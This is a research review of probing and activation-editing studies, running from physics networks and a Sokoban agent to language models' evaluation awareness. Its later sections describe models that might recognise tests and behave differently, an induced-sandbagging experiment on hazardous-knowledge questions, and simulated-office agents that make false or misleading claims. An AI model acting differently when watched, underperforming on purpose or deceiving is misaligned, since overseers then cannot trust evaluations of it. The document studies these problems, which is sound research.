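Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested whether networks use conserved quantities such as energy. They trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next angle and velocity, then fitted a ridge probe that read the energy with an R² of 1.00. Next, they took many pairs of states, a target s and a donor s′, and gave the target's activations the donor's position along the probe's direction. They ran the network for one step and recorded the change in its output, Δg. Their measure of use is the correlation over all pairs,

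τ = corr(Δg, Δφ), where Δφ = φ(s′) − φ(s)

and φ is the energy. If the output rises and falls with the donor's energy, τ is close to 1. If the output doesn't follow it at all, τ is close to 0. For example, donors with 1, 2 and 3 more units of energy than the target might change the output by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which gives a τ of 1. Changes a hundred times smaller would give the same τ, because a correlation measures how consistently the output follows the energy and not by how much.

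For the network's own predictions, τ was −0.01. Liao and Cao then froze the network and trained a new output stage on the same activations to predict the widest angle the pendulum would reach, which depends on its energy. The same edit now gave a τ of 0.97, and the output responded 25 times as strongly as it did to a random edit. Other systems gave similar results.

| System | Conserved quantity | Probe R² | τ, next state | τ, new head |
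|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Coil and capacitor | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Particle pulled towards a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Two bodies in orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |

Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses a fact. In these tests, however, only the head has a new objective, and the original network never starts to use the energy. A head trained to predict something that depends on energy has to respond to energy, so a high τ is unsurprising. A more conservative estimate of τ for the pendulum's head was much lower, at 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.28).

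Liao and Cao have better evidence for the role of the objective from waves on a 32-point grid, where they trained separate networks. The network trained on the energy encoded it almost perfectly (R² of 0.99), while the one trained to predict the next state barely encoded it (0.13). They also list the wave among their cases of encoded but unused energy, but on these figures the next-state network hardly encoded it.

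A τ near 0 does not prove that the network ignores the energy either. Extra energy should make a pendulum move faster in whichever direction it is swinging. The predicted velocity could therefore respond strongly to the energy while the rightward and leftward effects cancel out in the correlation. Liao and Cao's comparison with random edits uses slopes, which can cancel in the same way.

Duplicate encodings can also lower τ. The head's τ was 0.70 with 16 hidden units and 0.19 with 64, although the probe read the energy equally well from both networks. Liao and Cao think that wider networks encode the energy along more directions, so changing one has less effect. But they repeated the next-state test on up to 16 directions at once and still found no use of the energy. This result is also plausible because a network that receives the pendulum's full state does not need its energy.

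Some conserved quantities affect the output for a trivial reason. Total momentum is a weighted sum of velocities, so in a network that outputs velocities, editing the momentum can change the output directly. Liao and Cao treat these cases separately. They report that τ went from −1.02 to 0.60 when they trained a head to output a curved function of the momentum instead. No correlation can be below −1, so −1.02 must be either an error or a measure other than a correlation.

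### A larger model, and a test under new conditions

Liao and Cao repeated the test on Poseidon-B, a publicly available network with 158 million parameters that other researchers had pretrained to simulate fluids and other physical systems. On 512 fluid flows, a probe read the kinetic energy from the middle of the network with an R² of 0.92. τ was 0.06 for the network's own prediction and 0.85 for a new head on the same activations. The objections to the pendulum result apply here too, but this network was not designed for the experiment.

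The effect of an edit also depended on the layer. Probes could read the total flow in one direction almost perfectly from both the middle of the network and a layer near the output. But its τ was only 0.06 in the middle, compared with 0.36 near the output, where the total is nearly a simple sum of the predicted values. Kinetic energy, which depends on the squares of the velocities, still had a τ of only −0.04 in the later layer.

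Finally, they tested whether their measure predicts failure under new conditions. They used twelve models of a task that a network can solve either with the relevant conserved quantity or with a shortcut that works only on the training data. A probe read the quantity with an R² of 1.00 from all twelve. For each model, they calculated the gap

γ = τ(output that depends on the quantity) − τ(next-state output).

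Six models relied on the shortcut. Their average gap was −0.13, and their accuracy fell to 14% when the shortcut stopped working. The other six had an average gap of 0.66 and an accuracy of 100%. The correlation between gap and accuracy was 0.97, but it mostly reflects the difference between the two groups. The measure distinguished models that rely on a shortcut from models that don't, which the probe could not do. It is not yet known whether the measure can predict intermediate degrees of failure, or failures of a large model on its real task.

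### A model that conserves the wrong quantity

A model can also use a different conserved quantity from the one the observer has in mind. *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?* (Wang, 2026) studies models that predict a physical system's future in latent states. Engineers often give such a model a symplectic update rule, which keeps some energy-like function of the latent state almost constant, but this function need not be the physical energy. In the extreme case, a model that stored the number 7 in one unit would conserve it perfectly even while the pendulum it was simulating sped up.

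Wang therefore converts each predicted latent state back into positions and momenta, calculates the true energy from these, and works out how many steps the prediction is guaranteed to stay close to the correct energy:

T = (mε − ε₀ − ε_r) / δ, rounded down.

Here ε is the permitted distance from states with the correct energy, and m converts this distance into an energy error. The error from encoding the first state is ε₀, the error from reading out the result is ε_r, and the largest change in the decoded energy per step is δ. For example, if mε is 1, ε₀ + ε_r is 0.1, and δ is 0.05, the guarantee lasts for 18 steps.

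When Wang gave models of an orbiting body its true position and momentum, all five models with the symplectic rule obtained a guarantee of at least one step within the main range of tolerances, and none of the five without it did. This advantage disappeared when the models had to learn their own latent coordinates. On the pendulum, the guarantee lasted about 23 steps with the rule and 22 without it. In the learned coordinates for the orbit, a symplectic model's own energy-like quantity changed by only 0.034 per step but did not match the body's true energy or angular momentum, so an observer who checked only that quantity would have trusted the model too much.

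Wang had more success with a small additional network that learned to output a quantity that stays constant along each trajectory but differs between trajectories. The network received no energy labels, but on the pendulum its output predicted the true energy with an average R² of 0.98. Adding it extended the guarantee to about 29 steps, and seven of eight runs did better than the unconstrained model. All these systems are small, and Wang makes no claim about larger ones.

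### Plans that a Sokoban agent uses

The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied is the clearest example of a reward-trained agent that uses the information probes find in it. It has no separate world model. Bush and colleagues probed for the agent's own future path, and for whether a box would leave a given square again and in which direction. The agent encodes both in advance.

The table gives the average F1 score over the five possible answers, calculated from their detailed results for the agent's last layer.

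| Fact | Input to the probe | Agent's activations | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next move onto the square | One square | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| | 3 × 3 patch | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box off the square | One square | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| | 3 × 3 patch | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The agent's plans also improve when it has more time to compute. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five steps at the start of an episode, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate, even though the board had not changed.

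To test whether the agent uses these plans, they designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted the edit as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. They tested this on 200 levels for the agent's path and 200 for the path of a box, and compared the results with those from random vectors of similar size.

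| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random | Box's path: probe vectors | Box's path: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The comparison matters because the random edits often succeeded. For the agent's path, their success rates had standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points across sets of vectors, so a researcher who tried only one random vector could have got a very misleading baseline.

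The best evidence that the edits did more than disrupt the agent is that some made it play better. In another 200 levels, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target straight away blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent normally failed all 200 levels, but it solved most of them when given time to compute before moving. Adding the right plan to its activations also let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. The effect of some edits depended on the layer. In the second layer, changing the agent's planned path worked well, but changing the box's planned path did no better than a random edit.

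### Whether representing a fact requires using it

Researchers can agree on all of these results and still disagree about whether the pendulum network represents energy. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes three senses of "representation".

| Sense | What it requires | Does the pendulum network represent energy? |
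|---|---|---|
| Information | An internal state depends statistically on the fact | Yes |
| Usable | The information is relevant to the system's goals, or in a format that later stages could read | Yes by format, no by relevance |
| Used | The state affects what the system does | No, if the exchange test is right |

Baker and colleagues don't consider any of these senses more correct than the others, since each suits different research. The information sense is common in machine learning but so broad that a person's heart rate counts as representing excitement. Neuroscientists often adopt the usable sense when they fit linear decoders to brain activity.

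*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* holds that nobody should claim a model encodes a concept without knowing that the model uses it. *Does the brain represent words?* (2018) cites philosophers who consider a claim about representation incomplete unless it describes what produces the representation and what uses it. Li and colleagues, by contrast, treat use as a separate condition in their definition of a world model.

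One argument for the stricter sense is that it helps explain error. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual system carries as much information as before, so information alone cannot explain the mistake. Similarly, a parity agent might store "odd" after every even count and "even" after every odd one. A probe could learn the reversed code and recover the parity perfectly, but an agent that acted on the stored value would always choose the wrong last bit.

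A strict definition of representation, which counts only the facts an agent uses, could exclude facts that become important later. A rat looking for food in a maze has no use for the texture of the walls until it needs to climb out. A researcher who wants to know what a network could do after further training has good reason to look for facts the network encodes but doesn't yet use.

Distinguishing "encoded" from "used" resolves some disputes. Some of Allchin's agents played badly even though a probe could read the state from them. These agents had encoded the state, but only the edits could show how far they used it. The orbit dispute is also partly about words, but whether the network uses the force to predict orbits is a factual question, which researchers could test by swapping activations between orbits.

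Even a successful edit can leave doubt about which fact a direction encodes. In the parity agent, a direction could mean "the count is odd" or "pick 1 next". The two always coincide at the last step, so no edit there can distinguish them. An edit earlier in the run could, because if the direction holds the count, flipping it should carry through all the later updates and reverse the agent's final choice.

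## Language models: recognising a fact when asked and representing it unasked

Researchers can probe and edit a language model as they would a Sokoban agent, and they can also ask it questions. But a question becomes part of the model's input and changes its activations. Suppose a model is summarising a log file that contains a string of thirty bits. If someone then asks whether the number of 1s is odd, the model may count them and answer correctly. But the summary didn't depend on the parity, so the model may not have encoded it until it was asked.

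A correct answer is evidence that the fact was available and that the model can compute it on request, but it is weak evidence about what the model represents while doing something else. This difference matters a great deal when the fact is that the model is being tested. Developers use tests to predict how a model will behave in real use, and the predictions fail if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. A model that recognised a test only when asked whether it was being tested would not cause this problem, because ordinary tests don't include that question. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness.

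### Four ways to measure recognition of a test

| Measurement | What researchers do | What a positive result supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Ask the model whether a conversation is a test | The model can work this out on request | The question supplies the idea of a test, and its wording can decide the answer |
| Unprompted mention | Look for remarks about tests in the model's written reasoning | The idea came up without a question | A model can recognise a test and not write about it |
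| Probe without a question | Read the activations while the model processes the conversation | The activations encode a difference between tests and real use | The probe may have found a difference in wording or format |
| Effect on behaviour | Change the encoding, or the clues in the input, and compare what the model does | The model uses the fact | The change may affect behaviour for some other reason |

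A model could pass the first of these measurements and fail the other three. It could also encode the fact and change its behaviour without mentioning tests in what it writes.

### Asking directly

Needham, Edkins and colleagues ran the first systematic study of direct questions in 2025. As Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, describe it, the study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents carrying out tasks. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The corresponding human figure was about 0.92, according to Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*

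EvalDetectBench updates this method with 746 newer transcripts. A model reads a complete transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark or from live use. Its score for the transcript is the share of its answers that are "test". The researchers choose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well on one model can do little better than chance on another. Across twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest, so even newer models may well do better.

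The wording of the question had a large effect. On the same transcripts, taken from one benchmark of programming tasks and one of professional work, GPT-5.4's answer was "test" at most 5% of the time when the question was about the motivation for the conversation, and more than 89% of the time when it was about where the conversation came from. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can contain a realistic piece of work, but the difference makes it hard to tell what the model represented before it was asked.

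Scores also depended on which model had written the transcript, which accounted for about 11% of the variation. Every judge rated transcripts of real use as more like real use when Claude had written them. This dependence can change the ranking of the models under test.

A question that mentions tests might also make every transcript look more like a test to the model. AUROC gives some protection against this. If two transcripts score 0.6 and 0.2, and the question adds 0.2 to both, their order stays the same and so does the AUROC. This protection fails if the question affects ambiguous transcripts more than clear ones. AUROC also doesn't address the larger problem that the model may not consider whether the transcript is a test until it reads the question.

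Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on how well models recognise tests unasked, reasoning that a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so otherwise. The judge also has the advantage of reading the finished transcript, while an agent at work has only the part so far. The bound assumes that models answer honestly, which neither this study nor earlier ones tested. Even if they do, the bound isn't strict, because a network can encode a fact that it fails to report.

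### Probes that may have found the format

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used probes because they worried that asking a model about tests might produce the awareness they wanted to measure. To find a direction for "test" in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, they averaged its activations on texts about testing and on contrasting texts, then subtracted one average from the other. Their preferred probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on a set of test and deployment examples. Random directions scored 0.517, and classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its special characters scored below 0.6. The researchers picked the probe's layer by its score on the same examples, so 0.816 is probably a little too high.

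They then applied the probe to prompts from four evaluations of deception. It classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as tests, depending on the evaluation. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues extended this kind of probing to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size.

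The main weakness of these studies is that test prompts usually come from benchmarks and real ones from chats, and the two look different. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that more structured prompts tended to count as tests, and that the probe responded to ordinary users' maths questions as if they were tests. Devbunova built four sets of prompts to separate format from purpose, then trained two probes on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, the standard one using only benchmark questions and ordinary user requests and the second using all four sets. The table gives the share of each set that each probe classified as tests.

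| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test prompts in a casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect the benchmark format. Rewriting requests in an academic tone, but without the benchmark layout, barely changed its output.

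The second probe may not have found the real distinction, although it seems to have. The casual test prompts were all opening lines from one collection of dialogues, so the probe could have learned to recognise that collection. It also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as real use, which suggests that it had not found a general encoding of "this is a test".

Even if a probe responds to format, the model may still have recognised that it is being tested. Format is good evidence of a test, so a model could recognise one by its layout, as a student recognises an exam paper. To separate "this is a multiple-choice question" from "somebody is testing me", researchers need prompts where only one of these is true, drawn from more varied sources than Devbunova's.

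### What silence in the reasoning leaves open

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared probes with unprompted mentions of evaluation in six open models. They built their probe from sixteen pairs of prompts, which told the model that it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They applied it to real user requests and to prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, without adding any question about tests. In every model, the probe at the best layer separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.7. Some of this separation could again come from format, since all the real requests came from one source and all the test prompts from another.

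In the test for unprompted mentions, each model answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times. GPT-5.4 scored every output from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its strategy because it is in a test). For each model, at least 93.9% of outputs scored 0, and at most about 0.2% reached the level of explicit awareness.

The two measures hardly agreed on which prompts looked like tests. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the output's score stayed below 0.19 in every layer of every model, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If a share p of outputs score above 0, even a probe that ranked all of those outputs first could reach a correlation of only about

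√(3p(1 − p)).

For Olmo3-32B, which had the most such outputs (6.1%), the limit is about 0.41, so a correlation below 0.19 is evidence that the measures disagree. For Nemotron3-49B, which had 0.17%, the limit is about 0.07. The models produce so few of these outputs that there is very little to compare with the probe.

How often models mention being tested varies greatly. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs that tested for scheming. Models without a reasoning stage did so less than 1% of the time, but did not obviously behave as if unaware. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. A count of mentions therefore depends partly on how much a model writes about its situation, and a low count doesn't show that the model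 failed to recognise the test.

Training stages affected the two measures differently. In the Olmo models, the probe could partly separate tests from real use after pretraining alone, when the models had only learned to predict text. After fine-tuning on example answers, the separation improved and mentions became more common. In the larger model, mentions rose again after training for reasoning, from 3.8% to 6.1% of outputs, while the probe's performance stayed about the same.

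Heidari and colleagues also edited the activations along the probe's direction. Pushing them towards "test" raised the average output score by 0.2 to 1.5 points, so the direction can affect how much a model says about tests, though it may not affect anything else the model does. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Editing along their probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence about being in deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Some other edits recovered up to 25%, but editing along a direction associated with Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, so even a sizeable recovery is not good evidence that the model was using a belief about tests.

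### Noticing a simulation and suspecting a test

Agents often work for many steps in a simulated environment, which gives them more chances to notice something odd. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which AI agents assign their employees to projects over Slack, a workplace chat program. Private messages show that two data scientists, Alice and Carol, want to avoid their colleague Bob because he has harassed them. One of them has to work with him, and the other agents press for reasons. An agent that wants to protect its employee can lie, reveal the secret, refuse to explain or give in.

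Taraz and colleagues used a language model to search these agents' reasoning for signs that they had noticed they were in a test, which nobody had asked them about. The search covered 70 runs with seven open models and five agents per run, or 350 agents in total. The first search flagged 140 agents and 3,768 sentences, but only 38% of the sentences treated the world as artificial. Most of the others accurately described life inside the simulated office, for example by saying that events trigger the agent's actions. Counting every flagged sentence would have greatly overestimated how many agents had noticed anything.

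After this check, the agents fell into three groups:

- 90 (26%) suspected a test, meaning that their reasoning treated the situation, the people or the data as constructed
- 38 (11%) noticed only that the environment was simulated
- 222 (63%) mentioned neither

The agents that noticed only the simulation usually wrote about the clock, which moved forward each time they used a tool. One worked out that each check for messages took about five seconds, so four minutes allowed about 48 checks. The agent could observe this timing directly, and it was useful for planning. Suspecting a test goes further, because it concerns who built the world and why. Finding a lattice in cosmic rays would not answer that question either.

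Two DeepSeek models suspected a test in 74% and 68% of cases, and no other model did so in more than 18%. GLM-5.3 suspected a test in only 4% of cases, but in 36% it noticed the simulation without suspecting a test. These figures are based only on what the agents wrote, so they can't show how many of the 222 silent agents encoded either fact.

Suspicion had no clear effect on honesty. Among the agents for Alice and Carol, 83% of those that suspected a test made false or misleading claims, compared with 74% of those that noticed nothing. Most of the gap arose because the DeepSeek models were both more suspicious and more deceptive. With only 41 suspicious agents in the comparison, Taraz and colleagues can rule out a large effect but not a modest one. They also did not vary suspicion experimentally, so even a clear correlation would not have shown whether suspicion caused the deception.

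### A map before and after reasoning

Probes can also track what a language-model agent encodes during an ordinary task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. The prompt contained the whole grid as text, including the walls, the goal and the agent's position. The experimenters therefore had no information about the grid that the model lacked, so missing input cannot explain errors in the model's map.

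They recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason, and again after it finished reasoning, just before it chose a move. A probe received these activations and a cell's coordinates, and predicted what was in that cell. Repeating this for every cell gave a map.

On 11 × 11 grids, a nonlinear probe identified 75.7% of cells correctly and a linear probe only 39.1%. The resulting map showed the agent and the goal in roughly the right places, usually spread over several cells, but showed walls poorly. The most likely cells for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from their true positions, even on the largest grids. The nonlinear probe had 1,024 hidden units, so the probe itself may have done some of the reconstruction, which control tasks can test.

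After reasoning, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. Other probes predicted the agent's coming moves, and the best of them improved from 41.5% to 66.5% accuracy on the next move, compared with 25% for guessing. Reasoning improved the probe's predictions of up to four moves, but for five or more, the activations from before reasoning gave better results. Even then, the probe got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from representing its surroundings to choosing its next action.

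The probes read only a few positions at the end of the prompt and of the reasoning, so they measured what the model had copied there. Their results don't show that the model had lost the map, since it could still reread the grid in its input.

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the agent's wrong moves would have been correct on the map decoded from it. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 58% were correct on the decoded map, which suggests that an inaccurate map caused many of the errors. Some would match by chance, though, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal in an open grid. Over all moves, the decoded map predicted the agent's behaviour slightly worse than the true grid did. By their figures for each grid size, about 83% of moves were best on the decoded map and 87% on the true grid. If the agent had relied only on the decoded map, more of its moves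 should have been best on that map than on the true grid.

Their edits support the same conclusion. Replacing the activations of a single layer at the positions where the probes decoded the map did not change the agent's moves. Replacing activations in all layers at once did change them, but only at the grid text or at the position just before the move. So the best evidence for what the agent used comes from the grid in its input, and the map at the end of the prompt may have been a by-product.

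### What an agent has learned about its partner

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, tested whether language-model agents that converse fluently also have a good model of what the other agent wants. They used 160 negotiations between pairs of agents over deals such as job offers. Each deal covered five issues, and each agent had a private table of what every outcome was worth to it. On one issue, both sides wanted the same outcome. The researchers had generated the tables, so they knew both agents' priorities and could calculate the value of every possible deal.

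The agents reached agreement 96.2% of the time, in about six turns. Yet 76.6% of their deals missed the best outcome on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing. A random choice among the deals acceptable to both sides would have missed it about as often.

The researchers then had a language model read each finished transcript, along with one side's private table, and name the other side's top priority. It was right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This score is hard to judge without knowing how well a perfect reader could do, because the transcript may not contain enough information to identify the top priority, especially as the rules allowed agents to misrepresent their priorities in half of the negotiations.

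A second test avoids this problem. The same model read the transcript as an outsider with its own stake in such deals. In one version its private table matched that of the agent whose priority it had to identify, and in the other it had the opposite priorities. A reader relying only on the evidence would have given the same answer both times, because the transcript was identical. But the model's accuracy was 66.6% with the matching table and 51.6% with the opposite one. It was partly attributing its own preferences to the agent, so it scored higher when the two agreed. Rewriting the agent's messages in a firmer or softer tone made a difference of only 5.3 points.

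Li, Chen and colleagues put most weight on another comparison. When the model answered for one side and had to say what the partner believed that side's top priority was, it matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. They conclude that the agents follow the conversation better than the preferences behind it. But one model answered all the questions, for both sides, after reading the same transcript. It was therefore predicting its own answers, and the 72.5% agreement may largely reflect its consistency.

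All of these are answers to direct questions, so they reveal little about what the agents represented while negotiating. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's reports may differ from what guided its moves. The quality of the deals can be judged without asking the agents anything, but an agent with an accurate picture of its partner could also reach a poor deal by bargaining badly.

The simulated office provides some evidence from agents that nobody questioned in this way. Taraz and colleagues looked at whether Bob's agent worked out that Bob's colleagues were avoiding him. In 38 runs, neither Alice's nor Carol's agent clearly revealed this. Bob's agent explicitly considered the idea in eight of these runs and eventually dismissed it in six of the eight, although it was true. But in seven of the 38 runs, Bob's agent picked up the idea from another agent's message, which asked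 for the real obstacle and listed "a colleague" among the possibilities.

Alice's and Carol's agents guessed correctly more often. In 62 of 82 runs with a stricter confidentiality rule, at least one of them considered whether the other data scientist also wanted to avoid Bob. They usually reached this idea by reasoning from their own employee's secret, and the guess was right because the experimenters had given both women the same secret.
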